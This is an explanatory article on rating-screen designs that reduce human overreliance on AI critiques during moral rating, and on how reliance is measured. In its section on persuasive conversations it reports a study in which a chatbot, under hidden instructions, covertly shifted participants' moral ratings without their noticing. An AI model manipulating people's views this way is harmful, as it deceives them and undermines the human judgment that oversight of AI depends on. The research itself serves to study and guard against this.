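# Interface designs that reduce overreliance on AI critiques during moral rating

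## What a moral rating with an AI critique involves

A moral rating is a person's recorded judgment, on a scale or as a label, of how acceptable an action or a piece of text is. Some raters now see an AI-written critique beside the item, which points out its merits or flaws and often recommends a rating. The critique can bring up something the rater missed, but it can also be wrong, and a rater who accepts it without checking records the AI's mistake as their own judgment. To reduce this risk, some designs hide the critique until the rater has committed to a rating or asks for help, some leave out the recommended rating, and some have two AI advocates argue opposite sides. Researchers have tested most of these designs on questions with known answers, and only rarely on moral ones.

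### From item to stored label

AI developers collect moral ratings to train and test their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, a model learns to produce the kind of reply that raters score highly, so it can also learn errors that many raters share. Online platforms employ moderators who label posts as allowed or not. Researchers also collect moral ratings as data for their studies. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of whether language models conflate moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, such as good grammar, participants rated each action on a slider from −10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous).

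Ratings can also influence written policy. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four chatbot replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The same people scored criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10, with negative scores meaning "avoid this", positive scores meaning "do this", and the size showing how much they cared. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published those scores in *CoVal* (2026) and observe that people in such tasks rarely judge correctness alone, but also weigh neutrality against guidance, or empathy against directness.

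In most tasks, the rater reads instructions that define the scale, reads the item, picks a value, sometimes writes a reason, and moves on. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), for instance, raters read a Reddit-style post asking for advice, then scored four anonymous replies one at a time on six seven-point questions, with a button that reopened the post. The software stores each value with a code for the rater and the item, and the researchers later discard unusable entries and average or count the rest. They can't tell from the value alone whether a rater reasoned her way to it or copied it from an AI.

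### Why raters see critiques at all

People miss things, especially in long texts. In an early test of AI help at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to find flaws in summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. When a summary's writer had deliberately planted a flaw, labelers with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without.

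The labelers also rated each summary from 1 to 7, and the average for model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 when they saw critiques. Part of that drop probably reflects better judgment. On the summaries with planted flaws, the share of complaints that the summary's writer accepted as valid barely changed (73% without critiques, 71% with them), while the number of valid complaints rose by half. But the researchers had set up the model to criticize even a perfect summary, and they had no correct rating to compare with the 4.9.

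In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that comments on computer code. It caught more planted bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also invented more. Their result closest to everyday rating comes from ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that it had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates are not directly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group and the reviewers were reading its critiques. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from the labels and introduce new, more consistent ones.

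At Google DeepMind, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call this practice "rater assistance" and count under- and over-reliance among its hard problems. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) later studied both problems in fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. In a later experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy on those questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was correct but did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong, which means people took good suggestions without getting much better at catching bad ones.

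None of those experiments involved moral judgments, so the case for critiques of moral material rests on different evidence. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had language models list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider, and compared the lists with those of professional philosophers. Three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, 5,748 considerations were listed only by a model and 2,542 only by a philosopher. Other language models did the matching. No rater used the lists, so the study is evidence about what a critique could contain, but not about how it would affect a rating.

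*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which Lazar also co-wrote, offers some counter-evidence. Several models of the time did significantly worse than people at picking out the morally relevant features of a scenario when these were buried among irrelevant details.

### A reply about a loan

For example, a user tells a chatbot that her mother is going to lend her brother $2,000 on Saturday. The brother lost his job last month, has not told their mother, and made the user promise to keep quiet. The user asks whether she should say something. The chatbot advises her to talk to her brother tonight and give him until Friday to tell their mother himself. If he doesn't, it advises her to tell their mother before the loan is made.

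A rater has to score this reply from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 7 (entirely acceptable). *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar scale, from a clear moral violation at 1 to an entirely acceptable or praiseworthy situation at 7.

A critique appears beside the reply. It begins with praise for how the reply respects the brother's confidence. It then raises the objection that the reply leaves it entirely to the brother whether the mother ever finds out, so she may lend the money without knowing that he has no income. The last line gives a verdict of 2 out of 7.

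The objection depends on the false claim that the chatbot didn't tell the user to speak up after Friday. Raters will notice the error in seconds if they reread the end of the reply, but otherwise they will have only a fluent, sensible-sounding argument for a rating of 2.

The simplest interface shows everything on one screen as soon as the page loads, with the user's message and the reply on the left, the critique and its verdict on the right, and seven rating buttons underneath. The rater can read these in any order, or press 2 without reading the reply, and the software stores only the rating. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this arrangement "AI-first", in contrast to "human-first" designs, in which the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any AI advice.

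Experiments on reliance seldom show people the AI's advice from the start. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) counted 20 that used a sequential procedure, in which people decide in more than one step, and only 4 that used a concurrent one, in which the advice appears with the task (some used both). Asking for an answer before showing the advice lets researchers see what the advice changed, but it also changes the interface and may itself reduce overreliance.

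### Overreliance, underreliance and their causes

Suppose a rater would have given the reply a 6 on her own, but she reads a mistaken critique and gives it a 2. She has overrelied on the AI, which means she followed it when it was wrong and she would have done better alone. Underreliance is ignoring the AI when it is right and would have corrected the person. The rater would have underrelied if she had dismissed a critique that pointed out a real flaw she had missed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace both ideas to 1990s research on automation, which used the terms "misuse" and "disuse". They stress that reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude. To save time, a rater may follow an AI she does not much trust.

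The words "would have done better alone" narrow the definition. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance simply as accepting incorrect advice, which would include a rater who had settled on 2 for her own reasons before she glanced at the critique. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which a person overrelies only if her first decision was correct, the advice was wrong and she switched.

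Anchoring and automation bias are possible causes of overreliance. Anchoring occurs when the first value or opinion a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it. A colleague's "2" in the margin can have this effect, as can an AI critique. Even a rater who thinks the critique is poor may give a 4 instead of the 6 they would have given without it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among crowdworkers who labeled subjective material with suggestions from a language model. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labeling attributes of speakers, hid the model's labels until annotators had made their own judgment, to avoid anchoring them. The model still helped by catching examples that the annotators had overlooked.

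Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on the output of an automated system. Psychologists documented it in aviation long before chatbots existed. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They doubt that requiring awareness is enough, because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. A warning above the seven buttons might satisfy an awareness rule without changing the rater's behavior.

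Moral ratings pose a further difficulty because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, ethical judgments lack clear benchmarks for correct answers, which makes overreliance harder to detect. A changed rating is weak evidence of overreliance, since people also change their minds for good reasons. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that even short conversations with a chatbot can change people's moral views. The loan case avoids this difficulty because the critique describes advice that the chatbot did not give, which is an error whatever one thinks about promises to brothers.

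### What a critique can get wrong

Zhu and Lazar break moral reasoning into finding the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending something that fits the weighing. A critique can fail at any of these steps, and how easily the rater can notice the failure depends on the step.

A false statement about the item is the easiest error to catch because the rater can check it against the item on the screen. An interface can make the rater more likely to check.

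Now suppose that the critique describes the reply correctly but never mentions the user's promise to her brother. Rereading the reply will not reveal the omission unless the rater already has the promise in mind, so the rater has to think of it herself or learn of it from another source.

The weight a critique gives to a value is harder still to judge. A critique could get each detail right, including the promise and the loan, and arrive at 2 because it values candor toward the mother above anything else. Another could arrive at 2 for the opposing reason, that the promise is binding. No line in the reply settles which weighting is right, and thoughtful people will differ. If thousands of raters adopt one AI's weighting, a dataset meant to record a range of moral views will mostly record that AI's.

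McAleese and colleagues scored critiques of code for roughly parallel faults: invented bugs, missed serious bugs, and nitpicks. A reviewer who suspects that a bug is invented can often check by running the code, but a rater who suspects that a critique gives too much weight to candor has no such test.

### What a designer can change

A designer can change the plain screen by altering when the critique appears, who triggers it, what it contains and what the rater must do first.

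| Choice | Plain interface | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| When the critique appears | Together with the reply | After a delay, or after a first rating |
| Who triggers it | The software, every time | The rater, on request |
| What it contains | An assessment and a verdict | Evidence without a verdict; considerations for and against; opposing arguments from two AI advocates |
| What the rater must do first | Nothing | Answer a question about the reply, write down a reason, or record a rating |

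A critique's content depends partly on how the designer asks for it. The three leading models in Zhu and Lazar's study covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' considerations when asked for a list, but only 68 to 72% when they wrote free-form analyses of the dilemmas. A critique in prose may therefore leave out more than a checklist would.

Much of this design space was unexplored a couple of years ago. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a spreadsheet tool that attaches short critical "provocations" to an AI's own suggestions, but left open when and where these should appear and what form they should take. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) classified the forms of AI assistance in papers from four conferences between 2018 and 2021, and found few in which the person and the AI interact rather than the AI simply presenting its output.

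The four choices are also hard to vary one at a time. Asking for a first rating also delays the critique, and a debate between two advocates changes the content while giving the rater far more to read. An experiment may show that such a design works better than the plain screen without showing which change caused the improvement. In the loan case, a rater who must score the reply before anything else appears has to read it to the end, and that reading alone might expose the false detail, regardless of when the critique appears.

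## How far AI arguments and suggestions move moral and other subjective ratings

Changing the rating screen takes effort and often slows raters down, so it is worth doing only if critiques change ratings. Most of the evidence comes from moral experiments, in which people judged acts or dilemmas after an AI had advised them, argued against them or discussed the case with them. There is also evidence from a large experiment on labeling material that requires interpretation but not moral judgment. None of the moral experiments below tested a rater's usual task of scoring a chatbot's reply with a written critique beside it, so they provide only indirect evidence of how critiques may affect those scores.

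### Conversations designed to change a judgment

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight moderately immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions to shift the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other four acts, it made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

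Each conversation with the chatbot lasted five minutes, and the rating scale spanned eight points from end to end. When the chatbot pressed for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 of the 47 people had given a rating low enough to receive this treatment. When it pressed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after small talk.

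The chatbot did this without stating a verdict. It was instructed never to suggest a higher or lower rating, and to ask questions that drew attention to, for example, foreseeable harm or the pressures on the wrongdoer. Participants found it about as likable and convincing as the small-talk chatbot, and Teng and colleagues took this as a sign that they hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

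The sample was small, and the control group made small talk rather than spending five minutes discussing the act with a neutral partner, which might also have changed some ratings. The chatbot also always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. The researchers found no such drift over the five minutes, but high ratings in the small-talk condition did drift down over the following two weeks. The evidence for the immediate shift is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lasted. The evidence that the shift grew is weaker still, since neither group's ratings changed significantly between the second rating and the last.

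An ordinary critic isn't instructed to persuade, but one that finds fault with everything, like the OpenAI model that criticized even perfect summaries, still pushes raters in one direction.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used a better comparison, between two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that acting morally means following certain rules, even when breaking one would do more good. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

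The researchers scored the answers using process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings about a greater good, so it is acceptable under utilitarianism but not under deontology. In the other ten, the harm achieves too little to justify it, so the act is wrong under both theories. *I* is the share of the first ten acts that a person rejects, and *C* is the share of the other ten. Her utilitarian score is *U* = *C* − *I*, and her deontological score is *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects five of the first ten acts and nine of the other ten has *U* = 0.4 and *D* = 0.83. If a conversation leads her to accept two more of the first ten, *U* rises to 0.6 and *D* falls to 0.75. If she had instead become more willing to accept any harm, *C* and *I* would have fallen together and *U* would not have risen.

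Each model raised participants' scores for its own theory and barely changed their scores for the other. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations in deontological score and almost 1 in utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the gaps were still about 0.5 and 0.7. Both groups did the same things with opposite models, so practice or second thoughts can't explain the differences, although some people may have remembered their earlier answers.

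A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the conversations also affected views on policies they had not covered. People who had talked with the deontological model scored higher on deontology, and higher scorers were more likely to oppose proposed policies such as mandatory vaccination. The utilitarian model had no such effect. This is the weakest of Lyu and colleagues' findings, because they inferred the path from a statistical model and people with stronger deontological leanings may oppose the policies for other reasons. If it holds up, a rater who reads hundreds of critiques with the same slant might carry that slant over to items for which she saw no critique.

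### Advice and counterarguments on a screen

A critique beside a reply is more like written advice than a conversation. In the best-known test of such advice, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

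They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked them to judge one of two trolley dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas and reversed the majority judgment in the footbridge dilemma. The effect was almost the same whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT or from an unnamed moral advisor. Afterward, 80% said they would have judged the same way without advice, but the judgments they said they would have made still leaned toward the advice they had read.

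ChatGPT had given opposite answers to essentially the same question, so if there is a right answer, one group moved away from it. The size of the effect is less certain because Krügel and colleagues, as planned in advance, analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. These participants had presumably read most carefully, and distracted readers may be influenced less. No one gave a judgment before reading the advice, so we can't know how many people changed their minds.

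In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 130 participants in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, judged the switch and footbridge trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale before seeing any AI argument. Each then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing a case against their judgment, read it aloud, and judged again. In the switch dilemma, 32% moved to the other side of the scale, as did 37% in the footbridge dilemma. Committing to an answer first did not stop these participants from changing sides, but these figures don't show whether it held others back.

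About 40% of the older participants reversed their judgment in each dilemma, compared with 23% of the younger ones in the switch dilemma and 32% in the footbridge dilemma, but this age difference could be due to chance. Neither general trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who would reverse. People who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse in both dilemmas. This suggests that AI will influence raters most on hard cases, which are also the cases for which a developer is most likely to pay for human judgment.

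No group in this study read counterarguments from a human, so the study does not show that the AI was the reason for the reversals. There was also no group that answered twice without reading counterarguments. Some people may have wavered between 3 and 4 on the scale, and others may have wanted to please an experimenter who had just reminded them of their first answer. Tamura and colleagues say they cannot separate sensible updating from undue persuasion.

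Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg found that AI and human advice had comparable influence across nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found the same for everyday choices. In one, you have promised to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 and then learn that you could get $300 for it online. Ratings from people advised to take the selfish option and people advised to take the generous one differed by 13 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT but followed the two equally. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people trusted AI advisors less but still moved toward their advice.

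The one exception is *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, which gave people a randomly chosen assessment of their own moral outlook and then asked them which of two patients should receive a kidney. People told that they cared more about life expectancy then favored patients with more years to live, and the effect was stronger when the assessment was attributed to "expert psychologists" than to an "AI". On balance, though, telling raters that a critique comes from an AI will probably do little to reduce its influence.

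### A donation that advice did not change

By contrast, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no clear effect of AI advice on how much people chose to donate. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. Average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance. Participants still rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice.

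This is weaker evidence against influence than it looks, because the AI mostly went along with its users, and advice that agrees with people has little chance to move them. Nobody had told the AI to push for a particular amount. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.9. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. An AI that writes its critique before the rater has expressed any view can't go along with her in this way, so it will disagree with her more often.

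Averages also don't show whether people moved in opposite directions. The evidence that AI advice had no effect compared with no advice was modest, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

People may be less willing to change a decision when their own money is at stake. Changing a donation may cost a participant money, while moving a rating from 6 to 4 costs nothing. Raters also face no consequences for adopting a critic's view unless someone audits their work, so experiments with no money at stake are probably the better guide to rating.

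### Suggested labels on non-moral material

The largest shifts appear in studies of non-moral tasks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts of New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. A theme counted as the group's label if at least three of the five chose it.

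One group saw only the excerpt. The others also saw labels picked by GPT-4, in one of three formats: a line of "suggested tags" under the text, the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or the tags already highlighted among the answer options. The first group's labels matched 40% of GPT-4's, compared with 81% to 87% for the groups that saw suggestions, depending on the format. The difference persisted at stricter thresholds. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and on 38% when the interface had highlighted them in advance.

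Annotators were no faster with suggestions, but they reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they had not stopped reading altogether.

Moral raters may not follow a critic this closely. These annotators had just learned an unfamiliar list of themes, and may have taken the machine's suggestions as a reasonable guide to what the themes were intended to mean. Most people already have views about promises or family loyalty, and in the Hong Kong study those views were stable when the chatbot did not challenge them. However, the annotators saw only labels, while a critique also includes arguments, which could make it more persuasive.

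### Why assisted labels flatter the model

Developers often test a model by comparing its answers with human labels. A common measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the model's labels that humans also gave, and recall is the share of the humans' labels that the model also gave.

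Suppose a model marks 10 of 100 replies as unacceptable. Raters working alone also mark 10, but only 5 are the same ones, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Now other raters see the model's marks before they decide. They accept three of the marks that unaided raters would have rejected, and they leave unmarked three replies that they would have marked on their own but the model did not. They still mark 10 replies, but 8 now match, so F1 rises to 0.8 even though the model's output has not changed.

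Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was .47 when scored against labels people made unaided, but .79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When they repeated the test with Llama, an open model from Meta, the score rose from .44 to .79.

Some of the increase in the F1 score might reflect better labels, because GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that tired crowdworkers had missed. In that case, the old score was too low. But the score would rise in the same way if the annotators had merely copied the suggestions. Distinguishing these explanations would require labels from careful people who never saw the suggestions.

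Testing a different model on the assisted labels might not remove the problem, because labels that have moved toward one model have probably moved toward similar models too. Llama's labels agreed more with GPT-4's (an F1 of .62) than with those of unaided people.

AI-assisted labels can also change what a researcher concludes about people. Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which a speaker said that data had guided their decision about vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which changed this motive from a rare one to one of the more common ones.

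The loss of disagreement is easier to overlook, because high agreement among annotators normally counts as a sign of good data. When five people accept the same AI suggestion, their agreement partly reflects the suggestion. For moral ratings, losing disagreement could be worse than a shift in the average, because a developer may need to know how human opinion is divided. If half of all raters think the reply about the brother's loan deserves a 6 and half think it deserves a 3, a shared critique could erase that split.

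Overreliance could also make ratings depend on the critic's version. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If raters lean toward their critic, a dataset begun before such an update and finished after it would show a shift toward utilitarian ratings even if public morality had not changed.

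### When a change of mind is justified

Even a large shift in ratings does not by itself show overreliance, since people also change their minds for good reasons. Whether it is overreliance depends on whether people changed their ratings because of the reasons they were given.

Landes and colleagues tested whether the quality of an AI's reasons matters. In their experiment with 663 people, an AI recommended the selfish choice in a dilemma like the one about the laptop. Some participants saw sensible reasons for the recommendation, some saw no reasons, only a restatement of the situation, and some saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and resent a low price. Sensible reasons and no reasons worked equally well, and judgments across those two groups moved about 8 points toward the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Absurd reasons moved judgments about 7 points the other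 way. *Justification optional*, by the same team as the 2023 ChatGPT study, reports a similar result. Its 1,269 participants accepted advice without reasons as readily as advice with them, whether it came from a chatbot or a human.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if nothing looks wrong, defer to it. In an earlier experiment, they showed some participants the AI giving ridiculous answers, such as recommending potted plants as a remedy for lazy teammates. Those participants rated the AI much less trustworthy but followed its next sensible-sounding advice as much as everyone else did. So a rater who has caught an AI critic making several mistakes may still accept its next fluent critique.

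The conclusion about deference is slightly stronger than the data support. Everyone in the experiment already knew that $300 is more than $200, so a bare recommendation to take the money may have prompted them to supply that reason themselves, leaving the written reasons with nothing to add. A critique that raises a point the rater had overlooked might work differently, but the experiment did not isolate that case.

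In the loan example, the rater would have given the reply a 6 without a critique. If a critique reminds her of the user's promise to her brother, and she lowers her rating to 4 because she thinks the promise matters, the change is justified, even if other thoughtful people would have stayed at 6. If she lowers it to 4 to move closer to the critic's 2, she has deferred to the critic, and her rating no longer reflects only her own view of the reply. If she weighs the critique's objection carefully and accepts it, but it rests on the false claim that the chatbot never told the user to speak up, she has still over-relied on the critique, because she could have caught the error by rereading the reply.

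Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance toward the AI's rating that a person moves, so it measures how far they moved but not why. Asking raters why they moved is unreliable, because many of the people advised by ChatGPT believed they would have judged the same way without it. A lasting change may mean that people internalized the arguments, as Lyu and colleagues take it to, but people can internalize a bad argument as firmly as a good one. Giving different raters opposed critiques of the same item is more informative, because a group that follows whichever critique it sees cannot be responding only to the item's merits.

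Deference is also a problem in cases that the definition of overreliance excludes. A rater who copies a correct critic has not overrelied, and she may record a better judgment than she would have reached alone. But developers collect human ratings partly to find out where their models go wrong, and they can't learn that from a copied rating.

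## Measuring overreliance when a moral rating has no answer key

Researchers usually measure overreliance on tasks with a known right answer, such as spotting fake reviews. Most of these measures don't work for moral ratings, which have no answer key, so comparing overreliance between rating screens requires other kinds of evidence, each of which is incomplete.

### Counting right and wrong switches

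The simplest measure is the share of wrong AI answers that people accept:

overreliance rate = (cases where the AI is wrong and the person's final answer matches it) / (cases where the AI is wrong)

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that draws on several types of data, reports the opposite share, how often people overrode wrong advice. They did so 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did raise the overall share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The separate counts give no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, although the overall share alone would suggest that they helped modestly.

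This measure also counts people who would have been wrong anyway, yet 10 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that avoid the problem. Each person answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The researchers then keep only the cases in which the first answer and the advice disagreed and one of them was right:

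relative AI reliance (RAIR) = (times the person switched to the AI's right answer) / (times the person started out wrong and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance (RSR) = (times the person kept her own right answer) / (times the person started out right and the AI was wrong)

RSR and RAIR both run from 0 to 1. In a two-way choice, 1 − RSR is the rate of overreliance and 1 − RAIR is the rate of underreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI initially agree because, if the person's final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

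Neither number means much alone, because accepting all advice gives a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and ignoring all advice gives the reverse. In Schemmer and colleagues' own test, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase, and RSR hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), by contrast, explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

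### How far a rating moves

Moral raters usually pick a point on a scale, so they can move part of the way toward the AI. Of the common measures, Ibrahim and colleagues note, only weight of advice extends to this case:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

A rater gives the loan reply a 6, sees an AI critique with a verdict of 2, and changes her rating to 4. Her weight of advice is (4 − 6) / (2 − 6) = 0.5. A value of 0 would mean she kept her original rating, and 1 would mean she adopted the AI's. If she reacted against the critique and raised her rating to 7, the value would be −0.25.

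The formula is undefined when the first rating equals the AI's, because the denominator is zero. This will happen often on a seven-point scale. Small gaps are also a problem, because a rater who starts one point from the AI's rating can only score 0 or 1 unless she moves away from it or past it. It therefore helps to report the average number of points moved as well.

A medical experiment illustrates both the measure and its weaknesses. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again while seeing an AI's estimate. Their average weight of advice was 0.51, meaning they moved about halfway from their first estimates toward the AI's. The average was 0.54 with a ten-second countdown and 0.48 without one. Paying raters by the item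 may also increase their reliance on AI, since it gives them a reason to hurry.

The 0.51 comes from a modified formula, |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|). It gives the same value as the ordinary one when the final estimate lies between the other two, but it can't go below zero. The rater who moved from 6 up to 7, away from the AI's 2, would score 1/6, as if she had moved slightly toward it. People rarely give the same estimate twice, two weeks apart, and this formula counts any such change as reliance. No group repeated the task without the AI, so it's hard to say how much of the 0.51 comes from this ordinary variation.

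Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression model, which gave the experts' own first estimates a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. The result is reassuringly close to the other figure but has a similar weakness. The AI's estimate and an expert's second look both reflect what is in the tissue, so the AI would probably have received some positive weight even if the experts had ignored it.

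Pathologists can check whether moving toward the AI improved their estimates, because these images came with verified cell counts. On average, the experts' errors shrank. But labs need a minimum share of tumor cells for DNA sequencing, and the AI led experts to switch from the right side of that cutoff to the wrong side 38 times, and from the wrong side to the right side only 29 times. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 assisted estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right, because the 560 include other cases too.

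### What fails without a known right answer

Most moral ratings don't allow any of those checks because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, they may have no single correct answer. If nobody knows whether the loan reply deserves a 6 or a 3, we can't tell whether a switch from 6 to 3 belongs under RAIR or RSR.

Treating the majority rating as correct would let us keep using the formulas, but it would count a thoughtful dissenter as wrong and credit a critic that talks her out of her view with correcting her. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest looking instead at outcomes, such as whether someone who took advice reached her goal. That could work for career advice, but a rater who scores someone else's chatbot reply has no such goal against which to test the rating.

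Weight of advice can still be calculated without an answer key because it uses only the ratings, but it doesn't show why people changed or kept their ratings. For example, a stubborn rater and a careful one can both keep a rating of 6.

### Planting an error in the critique

One way around this is to include a factual question with a known answer in the moral task. In the loan case, researchers could randomly split raters into two groups. Both would see the same critique with a verdict of 2, but the first group's version would also falsely claim that the chatbot never told the user to speak up after Friday. If the first group's average rating is 3.6 and the second group's is 4.5, the false claim lowered ratings by 0.9 points. Researchers can tell that this drop is a mistake without deciding what rating the reply deserves.

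A single rater who gives a 2 after reading the false claim may have had a different objection all along, so researchers should rely on the comparison between groups instead of counting her as fooled. Ibrahim and colleagues propose combining planted errors with a record of whether people check the AI's output. The software could record how often raters scroll back to the end of the loan reply.

Planted errors don't show whether raters would notice flaws they can't check against the text, such as too much weight on candor, and a screen that improves fact-checking might not help with those. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than a real critic's. If there are too many, raters will become suspicious and check more than they would at work.

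### Opposite critiques of the same reply

Researchers can also randomly assign each rater a favorable or an unfavorable critique of the same item. This method has already worked on moral judgments in Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment, which used ChatGPT's advice for or against the sacrifice.

It can even yield a weight of advice without a first rating. Suppose each rater's final rating is a mix of her own opinion and the AI's rating, where *w* is the weight of the AI:

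final rating = (1 − *w*) × own opinion + *w* × AI's rating

Random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same average opinion, whether or not anyone recorded it. If *w* is the same in both groups, the opinions cancel out when we subtract one group's average rating from the other's, leaving *w* times the difference between the AI's two ratings. If the favorable critique rates the loan reply 6, the unfavorable one rates it 2, and the groups' average ratings are 5.2 and 3.6, then *w* = (5.2 − 3.6) / (6 − 2) = 0.4.

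People may resist harsh critiques more than kind ones, or the reverse. If so, the 0.4 combines two different weights, and separating them requires a third group that sees no critique.

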